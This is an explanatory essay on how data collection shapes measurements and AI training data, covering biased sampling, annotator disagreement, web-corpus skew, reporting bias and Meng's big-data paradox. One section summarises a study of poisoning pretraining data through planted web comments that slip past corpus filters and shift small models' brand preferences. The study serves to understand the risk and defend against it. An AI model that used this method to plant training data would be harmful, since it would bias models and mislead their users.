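Placing all of a region's weather stations in cities usually makes its measured average temperature too high, because cities are usually warmer than the countryside around them. Suppose cities cover 5% of a region and are 2 °C warmer than the rest. The region's true average is then 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 °C above the countryside's, but the stations' average is 2 °C above it, which is 1.9 °C too high even if every thermometer is accurate.

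A general formula covers both the error and the cases where there is none. Let y be the temperature at a place and p the chance that the place gets a station. Then, for the average reading,

bias = Cov(p, y) / E[p]

Here E[p] is the average chance of getting a station, and the covariance, Cov(p, y), measures how far that chance rises and falls with the temperature. In the example the covariance is 0.095 and E[p] is 0.05, so the bias is 0.095 / 0.05 = 1.9. If someone picks the sites by drawing map coordinates at random, p is the same everywhere, so the covariance and the bias are both zero. Picking sites at random is as much a human choice as building in the city, but a choice causes this bias only if it is related to the thing being measured.

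The Mars catalogue has a distortion of this kind that nobody chose at all. A new impact leaves a dark scar that stands out on bright dust and is hard to see on rocky ground. Wagstaff and colleagues expect meteoroids to hit both kinds of ground at the same rate, but the catalogue leans heavily towards dust. They divided the terrain into ten bands and compared the share of craters in each band, Oᵢ, with the share they expected from its area, Eᵢ, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

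D = Σ Oᵢ log(Oᵢ / Eᵢ)

D is zero when the shares match. It was 0.337 for the craters that people had found and 0.528 for the classifier's most confident finds, so the classifier had strengthened the human searchers' bias. When the team instead reviewed the 100 best candidates from each band, D fell to 0.316, slightly better than the human searchers. That improvement depended on knowing how much of Mars is dusty and how much is rocky, which the catalogue doesn't contain.

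Even a real distortion may do no harm. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high still records changes correctly. Bokulich and Parker give the example of a geologist who dates both an asteroid impact and the extinction of the dinosaurs. If a slightly wrong rate of radioactive decay shifts both dates by the same few million years, she can still tell whether the two events happened together.

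### Agreement between independent methods

Scientists often can't inspect every choice behind a measurement, but they can measure the same thing in a completely different way. The classic case is the French physicist Jean Perrin's argument that atoms exist, which some leading scientists still doubted in the early 1900s. If matter consists of molecules, a mole of any substance, such as 18 grams of water, contains the same number of them, called Avogadro's number. Perrin set out to measure this number in as many ways as he could.

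In one method, Jean Perrin let tiny grains of resin settle in water and calculated Avogadro's number from how quickly they thinned out with height, as air does on a mountain. He also used a microscope to track how far individual grains moved as water molecules knocked them about. Other estimates came from the blue of the sky, which depends on how air molecules scatter sunlight, and from the amount of helium that radium gives off. His 1913 book *Les Atomes* lists thirteen results, all between 6.0 × 10²³ and 7.5 × 10²³. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³.

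The argument is strong because methods with nothing in common are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. Suppose a faulty method had a one in ten chance of landing in Perrin's range by luck. Four unrelated faulty methods would have a one in 10,000 chance of all landing there. But if the four shared a faulty step that fixed their answers, they would either all land in the range or all miss it, and the chance would go back to one in ten.

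Perrin's own list contains a mild case of this. Three of the estimates that relied on resin grains came out between 6.8 and 6.9 × 10²³, about 14% too high. All three depended on the measured size of the grains, so an error in that measurement would have pushed them in the same direction. Similarly, if each of the weather stations had a mercury thermometer, an alcohol thermometer and an electronic sensor, all three types of instrument would give the same average, 1.9 °C too high.

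Independence is usually a matter of degree, as estimates of how often craters form on Mars show. From 2019 to 2022, NASA's InSight lander recorded tremors with a seismometer, which can detect an impact even where there is no dust to make the crater visible in photographs. Zenhäusern, Wójcicka and colleagues (2024), in *An estimate of the impact rate on Mars*, used the tremors to estimate that 280 to 360 craters more than 8 metres wide form each year. This is three to four times the rate estimated from photographs, which suggests that photographs miss most new craters. However, the new estimate still depends partly on photographs, because the team used six photographed craters to work out how big a tremor a crater of a given size produces. They also assumed that every tremor of a certain type was an impact, so the true rate could be lower.

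*Seismically detected cratering on Mars* (2024) also found 2 to 10 times as many impacts as the images show, depending on crater size. It adds only limited support because it relied on the same lander. Models based on craters on the moon and the ages of moon rocks provide better support, as they had already predicted two to three times the rate from images.

### Temperature and toxicity

Premise (1), that every dataset results from human choices, holds for every example in this section. Someone decided where to put the gauge, what counts as fresh and how many pixels to keep. Even an automatic station that runs for years without a visit does what its designers set it up to do.

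Premise (2), that those choices express a perspective, is much less secure. MNIST's creators shrank their digits because memory was scarce, and if that counts as a perspective, then so does any reason for a choice. Deciding to measure rainfall expresses an interest in rain, but it doesn't imply anything about how much fell. The premise is substantive only when the perspective affects the information recorded about the question at hand.

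Human choices affect the result far more often with a category like toxicity, which AI developers use to sort acceptable comments from abusive ones, than with temperature. Measuring temperature also depends on theory, and physicists had to choose its scale and definition. But ice melts at the same point for everyone, and instruments that work on different principles can be checked against one another, so when two thermometers disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Two readers who disagree about whether a joke is toxic may both be reporting their reactions accurately, and there is no fixed reference point to calibrate them against.

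A developer could make labeling toxic comments more like measurement by defining a toxic comment as one that tends to drive people out of a discussion. Then anyone could count how many people leave. But the developer would still have chosen that definition over others, such as a comment that insults a group or one that its target finds hurtful, and the choice would change which comments count as toxic. Counting departures more carefully can't settle which definition is right. Much of the text and many of the labels used to train a language model concern questions like this, though the same data also includes physical measurements such as the melting point of lead.

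## What should a label record when people disagree?

A developer who wants a model to recognise toxic comments or broken bones needs examples labelled with answers. These labels, called the ground truth, usually come from people. People often label the same example differently, so someone has to decide what to record.

### How people make ground truth

For specialised subjects, developers usually rely on experts. One popular dataset describes mushrooms by their physical features and labels each one edible or poisonous. Charlotte Högberg, Ericka Johnson and Kiri Wagstaff report in *Position* that the labels came from a field guide, which listed the edibility of some mushrooms as unknown. The dataset labels these mushrooms poisonous and does not show which ones they were. This is sensible for someone deciding what to eat, but a researcher who wants to learn what poisonous mushrooms have in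 common may be studying some harmless ones.

Experts also disagree. Two radiologists may read the same scan differently, and one radiologist may read it differently on a second occasion.

Developers often pay large numbers of people to label everyday subjects. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries helped label ImageNet, a huge collection of photographs. They checked whether each picture showed a given thing, and ImageNet includes only the pictures on which enough of them agreed. Most pictures that people disagreed about are therefore missing, which probably makes the collection easier to classify than photographs in general. Post-training can depend on far fewer people. OpenAI employed 40 contractors when it adjusted GPT-3 to human preferences, and its researchers warned that the contractors were "clearly not representative" of the model's users.

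Even when everyone agrees about a particular case, someone has to choose the categories. One team trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it was right 74% of the time. The team then regrouped the same pixels into 5 broader types and trained a new model, which was right 92% of the time. Much of the improvement probably came from the model no longer having to tell similar terrains apart. Which model is more useful depends on whether the people choosing a landing site need those distinctions.

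Högberg and colleagues conclude that every ground truth is a human construction, because different decisions would have produced a different one. They consider four objections:

- Datasets are simply the best available representation of natural facts. They reply that anyone who retraces the steps will find points where another choice was possible.
- An expert works like an oracle or a neutral sensor. They point to the radiologists who disagree with one another and with themselves.
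- More data, or more kinds of data, would solve the problem. They accept that it might improve a model but say it can't remove the choices.
- Documenting all this is too much work. They agree that it takes work and think it is worth the cost.

The reply about experts is convincing. The reply about natural facts shows only that people made choices. A patch of Mars can still have a correct label in both the 14-type and 5-type schemes.

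### Mistakes and differences of opinion

*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several reasons why annotators, the people who assign labels, disagree. An annotator may make a mistake through inattention or by misreading the instructions. The item may be ambiguous because information is missing. For example, whether a slur is hateful can depend on whether the writer belongs to a group that has reclaimed the word. Or people may agree on what the item means and still judge it differently, which Khurana and colleagues call polyphony. Everyone understands "I hate boomers", but people disagree about whether a generation can be a target of hate speech. Khurana and colleagues examined 64 papers on modelling subjective judgments and found that researchers still pay little attention to the difference between ambiguity and polyphony.

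Suppose ten radiologists look at an X-ray, and six see a fracture while four don't. The bone is either broken or it isn't, so at least four of them are wrong. A majority vote produces the label "fracture", but that label omits information people need to judge how far to trust it, such as the six-to-four split.

If each radiologist is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, each vote for a fracture multiplies the odds of a fracture by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each vote against divides them by 4. A six-to-four vote for a fracture therefore multiplies the odds by 4² = 16. If half of all such X-rays show fractures, the odds become 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If only one in ten does, they become 16 to 9, or 64%. The majority label is the same in both cases, as it would be if all ten had voted for a fracture. It leaves out the uncertainty and the record of how each radiologist voted, which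 could help identify the better ones.

Suppose ten people read a joke and six find it offensive. If all ten report their reactions accurately, the majority label, "offensive", discards four correct answers. It also omits who gave them, which matters if those four are the only members of the group the joke is about. If 1,000 jokes all split people this way, every majority label would be "offensive", and a model trained on those labels would get no information about the 40% of reactions that differed.

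The 60% figure is also imprecise. If the ten readers were a random sample of some population, the share of that population who find the joke offensive could plausibly be from 31% to 83%.

Real cases can mix mistakes with differences of opinion. Two radiologists may see the same hairline crack and disagree about whether to call it a fracture, and someone reading the joke may press the wrong button. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that shows a way to separate the two. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and gave a reason for each label. They then judged whether their own and each other's labels and reasons made sense, making 7,732 judgments in total. A label is probably a mistake if the annotator who gave it later rejects it, and probably a reasonable alternative if the others accept it even though they wouldn't have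 chosen it.

### Estimating error rates without the answers

When a question does have a right answer, a record of who said what can be more useful than a vote. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rates of people who compile patient records, even when nobody knows the patients' true answers. This seems circular, since we need the answers to find out who is reliable and need to know who is reliable to find the answers. Their method starts with a guess and improves it:

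1. Guess the true answer for every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct. For each annotator, calculate how often they give each answer when the truth is "fracture" and when it is "no fracture". Also calculate how common fractures are.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability of each answer for every item.
4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities in place of the guesses, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

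In step 3, the probability that the true answer is k is proportional to

πₖ × θ₁ₖ × θ₂ₖ × θ₃ₖ × …

Here πₖ is how common k is, and θ₁ₖ is how often the first annotator gives the answer they gave here when the truth is k. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through an example with three annotators. In terms of X-rays, suppose 20% show a fracture and the method has estimated these rates:

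| Radiologist | Reports a fracture when there is one | Reports a fracture when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% |
| B | 65% | 30% |
| C | 90% | 20% |

A and B report a fracture and C doesn't. The joint probability of these reports and a fracture is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975, and the joint probability of these reports and no fracture is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. Given the reports, the probability of a fracture is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%. The majority is probably wrong, because A and B often report fractures that aren't there and C rarely misses a real one.

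The method can also use answers from annotators who are consistently biased. Someone who always gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is as informative as someone who is always right, once we know that they are always wrong. But if someone says yes 90% of the time regardless of the truth, their answers don't help us find it.

This method assumes that, for a given true answer, each annotator's errors are independent of everyone else's. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) identifies this as the key assumption. If most annotators share a mistake, the method can make the labels less accurate.

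Suppose ten radiologists read 100 X-rays, of which 20 show obvious breaks, 10 show hairline fractures and 70 show intact bones. Seven of the radiologists learned from the same teacher to ignore hairline fractures, while the other three catch them. Everyone is right about the rest. The majority vote gives 20 fractures and 80 intact bones. Judged against that vote, the seven have perfect records, and the three appear to have raised 10 false alarms in 80 cases. Because the seven appear never to miss a fracture, the method calculates a zero probability that any of the 10 hairline cases is a fracture. The next round changes nothing, so the method stops. It ends up certain of the wrong answer on cases where the vote was only seven to three, and it rates the three radiologists who were right about them as less accurate than the seven who were wrong.

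The votes alone can't reveal the mistake, because they would look the same if the three really were seeing fractures that weren't there. The method has to favour one of these explanations from the start. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) does so openly, setting the initial error rates to reflect a belief that most annotators are consistent. Passonneau and Carpenter also acknowledge that if too many annotators deliberately give wrong answers, the model cannot separate "the truth from the lies".

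Shared errors can make a panel of annotators much less accurate. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine language models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's accuracy was 72%, compared with about 94% for independent judges with the same individual error rates. Across four datasets, Dawid and Skene's method and a vote weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of such gaps, even with access to the correct answers. However, the study counted the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct, so the models may have chosen a reasonable minority answer on some of the 51 items.

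A hospital could expose the seven radiologists' mistake by sending a few of the disputed patients for a more detailed scan. Even a handful of confirmed hairline fractures would show which group to trust. There is no such outside check for the joke.

### Keeping the disagreement

Perspectivism is the view that developers should preserve different judgments instead of merging them into one label. Khurana and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which developers consider several perspectives only during labelling, from a strong form, in which the model's answers should also reflect them.

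The simplest way to do this is to replace the majority label with a soft label, which gives the share of annotators who chose each answer. For the joke, this is 60% offensive and 40% not. If p is the model's probability for "offensive", the soft label changes the usual training penalty, −log p, to

−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = 0.6, not when p = 1, so the model learns that the joke divides people.

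Strong perspectivists may also want a model to predict what each person would say. Leonardelli and colleagues ran a competition in 2025 on both tasks, with four datasets. In the largest, 506 people had judged whether online replies in nine languages were ironic. The best system mispredicted individual labels 28.9% of the time, only a little better than the 31.6% error rate from always choosing the most frequent label. Systems did much better on a dataset in which the same four people rated how closely 500 pairs of questions matched in meaning. The average error there fell from 36% of the rating scale to 8%. But the annotators had also written explanations, which the best systems used and which may have partly revealed the answers.

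The competition also tested whether knowing about the annotators improves predictions. For the overall winner, a large language model, examples of a person's past labels helped a lot, but facts such as age and gender made almost no difference. A smaller model benefited from knowing nationality and ethnicity. The top three systems all predicted each annotator's label first, then added up the predictions to get the overall split. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach. Every annotator in the test had appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well these systems would predict the labels of new annotators.

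Perspectivist models are also worst at predicting dissenters, the people whose views a majority vote discards. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and found larger errors for annotators who disagreed more with everyone else. Having more labels from a person did not significantly help. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) found the same pattern when people named the unstated link between two pieces of text.

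One explanation is that the models learn mostly from what annotators have in common, so their predictions for each person shift towards the majority view. Another is that some dissenters were careless, and random clicking can't be predicted. Lowmanstone and colleagues relied on the datasets' creators to remove invalid labels, so their results can't fully separate these explanations.

Perspectivism can mislead if developers apply it to the wrong question. A soft label of 60% for the X-ray correctly records the share of radiologists who judged the bone broken, but the bone is either broken or not. Keeping the individual answers is still useful in both cases, because anyone who has them can calculate a majority vote, a soft label or Dawid and Skene's probabilities later, but nobody can recover the answers from a majority label.

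### Does diversity make labels more objective?

If one annotator's view is partial, collecting labels from many different people might seem to make the data more objective. Helen Longino's account of objectivity gives some support to this idea, but she asks for more than a mixture of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions that a community must meet:

- It has recognised places for criticism, such as peer review.
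- Its members share some standards for judging theories.
- Criticism can change what the community does over time.
- Qualified members have equal intellectual authority.

A typical labelling project doesn't meet these conditions, even if its annotators come from 167 countries. The annotators may share written instructions and have equal votes, but if they work alone and never see one another's reasons, they can't change one another's minds. The four annotators who reviewed one another's explanations came closer to what Longino had in mind, but they were a small group.

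The philosopher Sandra Harding proposes a more radical standard, "strong objectivity", which requires researchers to investigate themselves and their institutions as rigorously as their subject. Her school, standpoint theory, holds that all knowledge comes from some social position and that people in disadvantaged positions can notice things others miss. Under strong objectivity, a labelling project would have to examine who wrote the instructions and chose the categories, as well as who filled in the labels.

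In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to rate the fairness of short texts and record which parts of their background had influenced each rating. Some slowed down, considered other people's positions or admitted the limits of their own knowledge. But the task took 32 minutes on average for only two rounds of rating, and some of the reflection was emotionally demanding. The study shows that annotators can explain where their judgments come from, but it didn't test whether the explanations made the labels more accurate.

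Critics of standpoint theory doubt that race, class and gender have much influence on theories in physics, and ask whether people without scientific training should have as much authority as scientists. Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, raises a different objection, to Longino's view that a claim is objective once it has survived criticism from a diverse group. This makes objectivity a form of agreement, and "convergence is no guarantee of truth". Whole communities have accepted false theories. Longino answers that reality limits which practices succeed, since reading tea leaves won't cure anyone's hunger. Freedman replies that Longino assumes this without argument. She concludes that the real value of diversity is political, because it makes science respond to more people's needs.

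Freedman is right that agreement isn't proof, but she seems to undervalue diversity as a way of finding mistakes. She accepts that a larger and more varied group is more likely to notice a hidden assumption. If researchers have tested a drug only on men, someone who asks about women has found a gap in the evidence. A further trial, rather than the group's agreement, can then show whether the drug works for women.

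The kind of diversity also matters. Seven radiologists of seven nationalities would still miss the hairline fractures if they had all studied under the same teacher. A more varied panel gives a better picture of how different people react to the joke, but it doesn't also reveal whether the joke is really offensive, unless there is a moral truth that doesn't depend on anyone's reaction.

### Leaving room for criticism

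People outside a project can criticise its labels only if they can find out how the project produced them. Some dataset creators already publish datasheets that describe a dataset's purpose, collection and limits. Högberg and colleagues want creators to also explain in these datasheets which choices they made, how other choices might have changed the results, and what conditions a new use must meet. They also want reviewers of machine learning papers to ask for this information. People often use datasets for purposes very different from the original one. The Adult dataset, for example, is now a standard benchmark but was created to demonstrate a program for visualising data.

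Their more demanding proposal is for researchers to build several ground truths for the same problem and test models against each one. This could matter because, in a 2019 study of ImageNet, Recht and colleagues found that sampling photographs differently from the same source could change a model's accuracy by a large amount. Building extra datasets takes money and computing time, so it makes most sense where a wrong answer could do serious harm.

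Sometimes keeping one more category would be enough. If the mushroom dataset had kept "unknown" as a label, researchers could have trained one model with those mushrooms counted as poisonous and another without them, and compared the results. With only the two remaining labels, researchers can't tell which mushrooms to leave out.

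## Is the internet a fair sample of what people know and believe?

Most of the text that a language model learns from is unlabeled and comes largely from web pages, whose authors wrote for their own reasons. People who write a lot online differ from people who write little or nothing, so a corpus made from these pages could be a poor sample of what people believe even if every page were honest. It could still be a good source of what people know, because one good page can be enough to learn a fact.

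### From an event to a web page

Before a model can learn about an event from the web, someone has to notice the event, write about it and put the text online. Then a crawler has to reach the page. Small advantages at each of these four steps multiply. If a flood in a large city is twice as likely as one in a remote valley to get through each step, it is 2⁴ = 16 times as likely to end up in the corpus.

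Much of what people know never reaches the internet. A baker can feel when dough is ready but may never have tried to describe it, and a family's letters may stay in a drawer. Recent writing is more likely to be online than older writing because its authors usually typed it on a networked computer. C4, a corpus Google built from a web crawl in 2019, consists mostly of documents published after 2011, according to Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*.

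### What a crawler reaches

Many developers start with the archives of Common Crawl instead of crawling the web themselves. Common Crawl is a nonprofit organisation that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives them away. It publishes a new crawl about once a month, usually with more than two billion pages. It cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 large language models released between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data.

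Two billion pages are still only part of the web. Common Crawl's program obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner tells crawlers what to leave alone. To decide which addresses to visit first, it uses a score called harmonic centrality, which for a site x is

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

Here d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from another site y to x, and the sum runs over all other sites. A site gains 100 points if 100 others link to it directly, but only 25 if those 100 are each four links away. This is a sensible way to avoid spam, which reputable sites rarely link to, but it also gives low priority to a village newsletter that nobody links to.

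The result is not a random sample of the internet, as Ziems and colleagues point out. It favours wikis, news sites and blogs, and it leans heavily towards English. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, compared each language's share of Common Crawl's pages with the share of the world's people who speak it. The last column of this table divides the first share by the second:

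| Language | Share of pages | Share of people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| French | 4.4% | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

English has by far the most web pages, but Japanese and German have more per speaker. That ranking depends on who counts as a speaker. The ratio for English is based on about 1.5 billion speakers, most of whom speak it as a second language, and it would be much higher if only native speakers were counted. Arabic has few pages per speaker however speakers are counted, with about a twentieth as many as Japanese.

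The page counts are also approximate, because Common Crawl assigns each page to the main language its software detects and checks only ordinary web pages, not formats such as PDF. Counting whole websites instead of pages gives English a somewhat larger share. W3Techs (2026), which surveys website technology, found that English accounted for 49.7% of sites with a known language on 30 June 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.1% and German at 6.0%.

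Common Crawl acknowledges that its data "has always been biased towards English content" and has asked speakers of other languages to suggest sites. Vaughan, an engineer there, reported that 67 people had helped add more than 4,700 addresses. That number is tiny compared with two billion pages, but each address is a starting point that may lead the crawler to many more.

When a language has few web pages, a handful of publishers can supply a large part of them. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) measured how much of FineWeb-2, a public multilingual web corpus, comes from state media. The share is 0.2% for Chinese and 1.0% for Russian, because so much other text exists in those languages. It is 3.4% for Turkish, 5.3% for Arabic and between 5% and 18% for several languages with little text online. In these languages, a model has fewer independent accounts to learn from on subjects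 where a government wants its citizens to believe something, though state media can report other facts, such as football scores, as accurately as anyone. Some of the differences between languages may come from how the corpus was crawled and filtered, not from how much each government publishes.

### Who writes the pages

Even within one language, a small number of people write most of the text. Ziems and colleagues report that people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies are overrepresented among the active minority of users who produce most web content. They cite a 2018 article by the computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who found that about 2,000 people, 0.04% of the English Wikipedia's registered editors, had written the first versions of half its articles. The figure somewhat exaggerates their control, since other people can rewrite an article and many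 people register without editing much, but whoever starts an article still decides that its subject deserves one.

Wikidata, a database of facts that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, gives some evidence of whom those volunteers cover. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) looked at which languages people in the database are listed as speaking or writing. English appeared for 29.8% of people and German for 26.5%. Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers, appeared for only 0.17%, while Czech, which has roughly ten million, appeared for 7.4%. It seems more plausible that someone has been unusually diligent about adding Czech records, or about filling in the language field, than that the Czech Republic has produced over forty times as many notable people as the Hindi-speaking world.

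The share of women also varies widely, from 3.6% of the people listed with Latin to 29.7% for English and 47.2% for Czech. The Latin figure is probably low largely because for centuries few women had the chance to study the language or publish in it, so even a complete database would contain few of them. The gap between German, at 18.1%, and Czech is harder to explain by history and may have more to do with the people compiling the records. The percentages alone don't show how much of the variation comes from past inequality and how much from uneven record-keeping.

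Language models now write some web pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimated how many such pages were in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl, but its figures are less certain outside English because its detector's accuracy varied by language. A page that a model wrote based on earlier pages usually adds no new observation of the world, so a thousand such pages shouldn't count as a thousand independent sources.

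### People leave out the obvious

Even a corpus that included everyone's writing in perfect proportion would give a distorted picture, because how often people write about something doesn't match how often it happens. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, called this reporting bias. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times, although everyone breathes thousands of times a day and very few people ever commit a murder. "Were late" appeared 15 times as often as "were on time". Phrases such as "my eyes" or "her eye" were about 390 times as common as the same phrases with "spleen", though nearly everyone has both.

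The clearest of their examples compares crashes with mentions of crashes. The first column here gives the number of crashes in the United States in 2006, and the second gives the number of times the web text mentioned a crash or accident of that kind:

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
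| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the mentions weren't limited to American crashes or to that year. Per mile travelled, a motorcycle was about 650 times as likely to crash as a plane, but someone who judged the danger of each vehicle by how often people write about its crashes would conclude that planes are more dangerous.

Gordon and Van Durme attribute the pattern to two habits. First, people give as much information as the listener needs and no more, a rule of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice described. They rarely mention that a man has two legs or that a pencil is yellow, because the listener would assume so. Second, they write about what people find interesting or important. Reports of a forest fire give the number of homes destroyed but not the number of chipmunks killed, even if readers couldn't have guessed either figure.

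Reporting bias caused trouble for early systems that tried to collect general knowledge. Cyc, a long-running project to give a computer common sense, once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone it had records of from that period was famous. Knext, a program that extracted general claims from text, found 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. The true claim was more common, but counting is a poor way to settle a question of astronomy. When people rated 480 of Knext's claims, they rated those it had found at least twice higher than those it had found once, but finding a claim many more times made little further difference.

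People do reveal the obvious indirectly, however. Someone who writes "both my legs hurt" assumes that a person normally has two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" shows that the writer expected it to break, and "the tree had no branches" would be odd to write if most trees had none. Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking for sentences like these instead of counting direct statements. A language model might learn from such sentences without being instructed to, because predicting what comes after "I dropped the glass, but" is easier for a model that has learned what usually happens to dropped glasses.

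Reporting bias is a strong argument against assuming that how often something appears in text matches how often it happens, but a weaker argument that the true frequencies can't be learned from text. Some pages state the true frequencies outright. A table of accident statistics, for example, is better evidence of how safe flying is than 600,000 mentions of plane crashes.

### Text written for the crawler

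The people who wrote these examples weren't trying to influence a language model, but someone could. Anyone who can comment on an article can add text to a page that a crawler may later collect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of this planted text would end up in a training corpus in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They ran the experiment on stored copies of web pages, so they posted nothing on real sites.

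Of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments. When the team replaced those comments with planted ones, 71.9% survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the survivors got past the filters. Multiplying the three gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13% of all the pages. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus whose filters the team used. The comparison is loose, because 0.13% is a share of the pages before filtering and Wikipedia's figure is a share of a finished corpus. The estimate also covers only one set of filters, and it may be too high, since many sites have defences against automated comments that aren't visible in a stored page. Still, the filters offered little specific protection. They judge a page as a whole, so a planted comment can get through on the strength of the article above it.

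Text can enter a corpus and still have little lasting effect on a model's output. The team trained several small models on text that included planted statements favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, planted text amounting to 0.1% of the training tokens raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5% of test cases to 71.5%. Post-training on ordinary conversations removed most of the measured effect, lowering the preference to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a model trained without the planted text. The larger models lost more of the effect than the smaller ones.

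Graf and colleagues worry most about languages with little text online, where the same amount of planted material would make up a larger share. In some of these languages, state media already supply up to 18% of the pages.

### Why a bigger sample can still be wrong

It is tempting to think that a corpus of trillions of words must be so large that these problems average out. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gave an exact formula for when that happens. Suppose we want the average of some quantity in a population, such as the share of voters who support a candidate, but have data on only a fraction f of the people. The error of the average in our data is then

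error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the quantity, which measures how much it varies between people, and ρ is the correlation between a person's value of the quantity and their chance of being in the data. For example, if supporters and opponents are equally likely to answer a poll, ρ will be close to zero.

The formula follows from the one for badly placed weather stations, bias = Cov(p, y) / E[p]. Replace the chance p with R, which is 1 for a person in the data and 0 for anyone else:

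1. The average of R is f, so the error is Cov(R, y) / f.
2. A covariance equals the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)).
3. The error is therefore ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ / f, which simplifies to Meng's formula.

These steps hold whether or not the sample is random, but they require the recorded values to be true. Lies and jokes therefore add further error.

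Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. Imagine a poll with answers from 1% of eligible voters, which is about 2.3 million people. If half of all voters support the candidate, σ is 0.5. Suppose ρ is 0.005 in size, which is close to what Meng estimated for Donald Trump's supporters, who were slightly less likely than others to report their choice. Then

error = 0.005 × √(0.99/0.01) × 0.5 ≈ 0.025

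or 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of n people has a typical error of σ/√n, and 0.5/√400 is also 0.025. The answers of 2.3 million people are therefore about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

A correlation of 0.005 means that about 0.95% of the candidate's supporters answered, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. This small difference in behaviour makes supporters 47.5% of the sample when they are 50% of the population. Collecting twice as many answers in the same way would raise the rates to 1.9% and 2.1%, but supporters would still be 47.5% of the sample.

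A larger sample makes the wrong answer look more certain. For a poll of 2.3 million people, the usual formula for a margin of error, which assumes random sampling, gives about 0.06 percentage points, but the real error is about 40 times that. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

More data would help if it covered nearly everyone, because (1 − f)/f falls to zero as f approaches 1. But if the selection is stronger, with ρ = 0.05, the error is again 2.5 points even when the sample includes half the population (f = 0.5). A sample of about 115 million American voters would then be no more accurate than 400 chosen at random. Meng compares random sampling to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the cook has stirred it well.

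Meng draws two lessons that also apply to training data. A small, carefully collected dataset deserves far more weight than its size suggests, and nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because the sample includes only people who answered. He could estimate ρ for the election only because the votes were later counted.

### A test with vaccination surveys

The COVID-19 pandemic provided another rare case in which researchers could check large surveys against an official count. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three online surveys with figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on how many adults had received a first dose. This is how far off each survey was in May 2021:

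| Survey | Responses | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | About 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 per round | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | About 1,000 per round | 4.2 points |

The Facebook survey was the largest and the least accurate. In April 2021 its estimate was no better than one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. The official figures were imperfect, but even if they were off by 5%, the survey would still have been wrong by at least 14 points.

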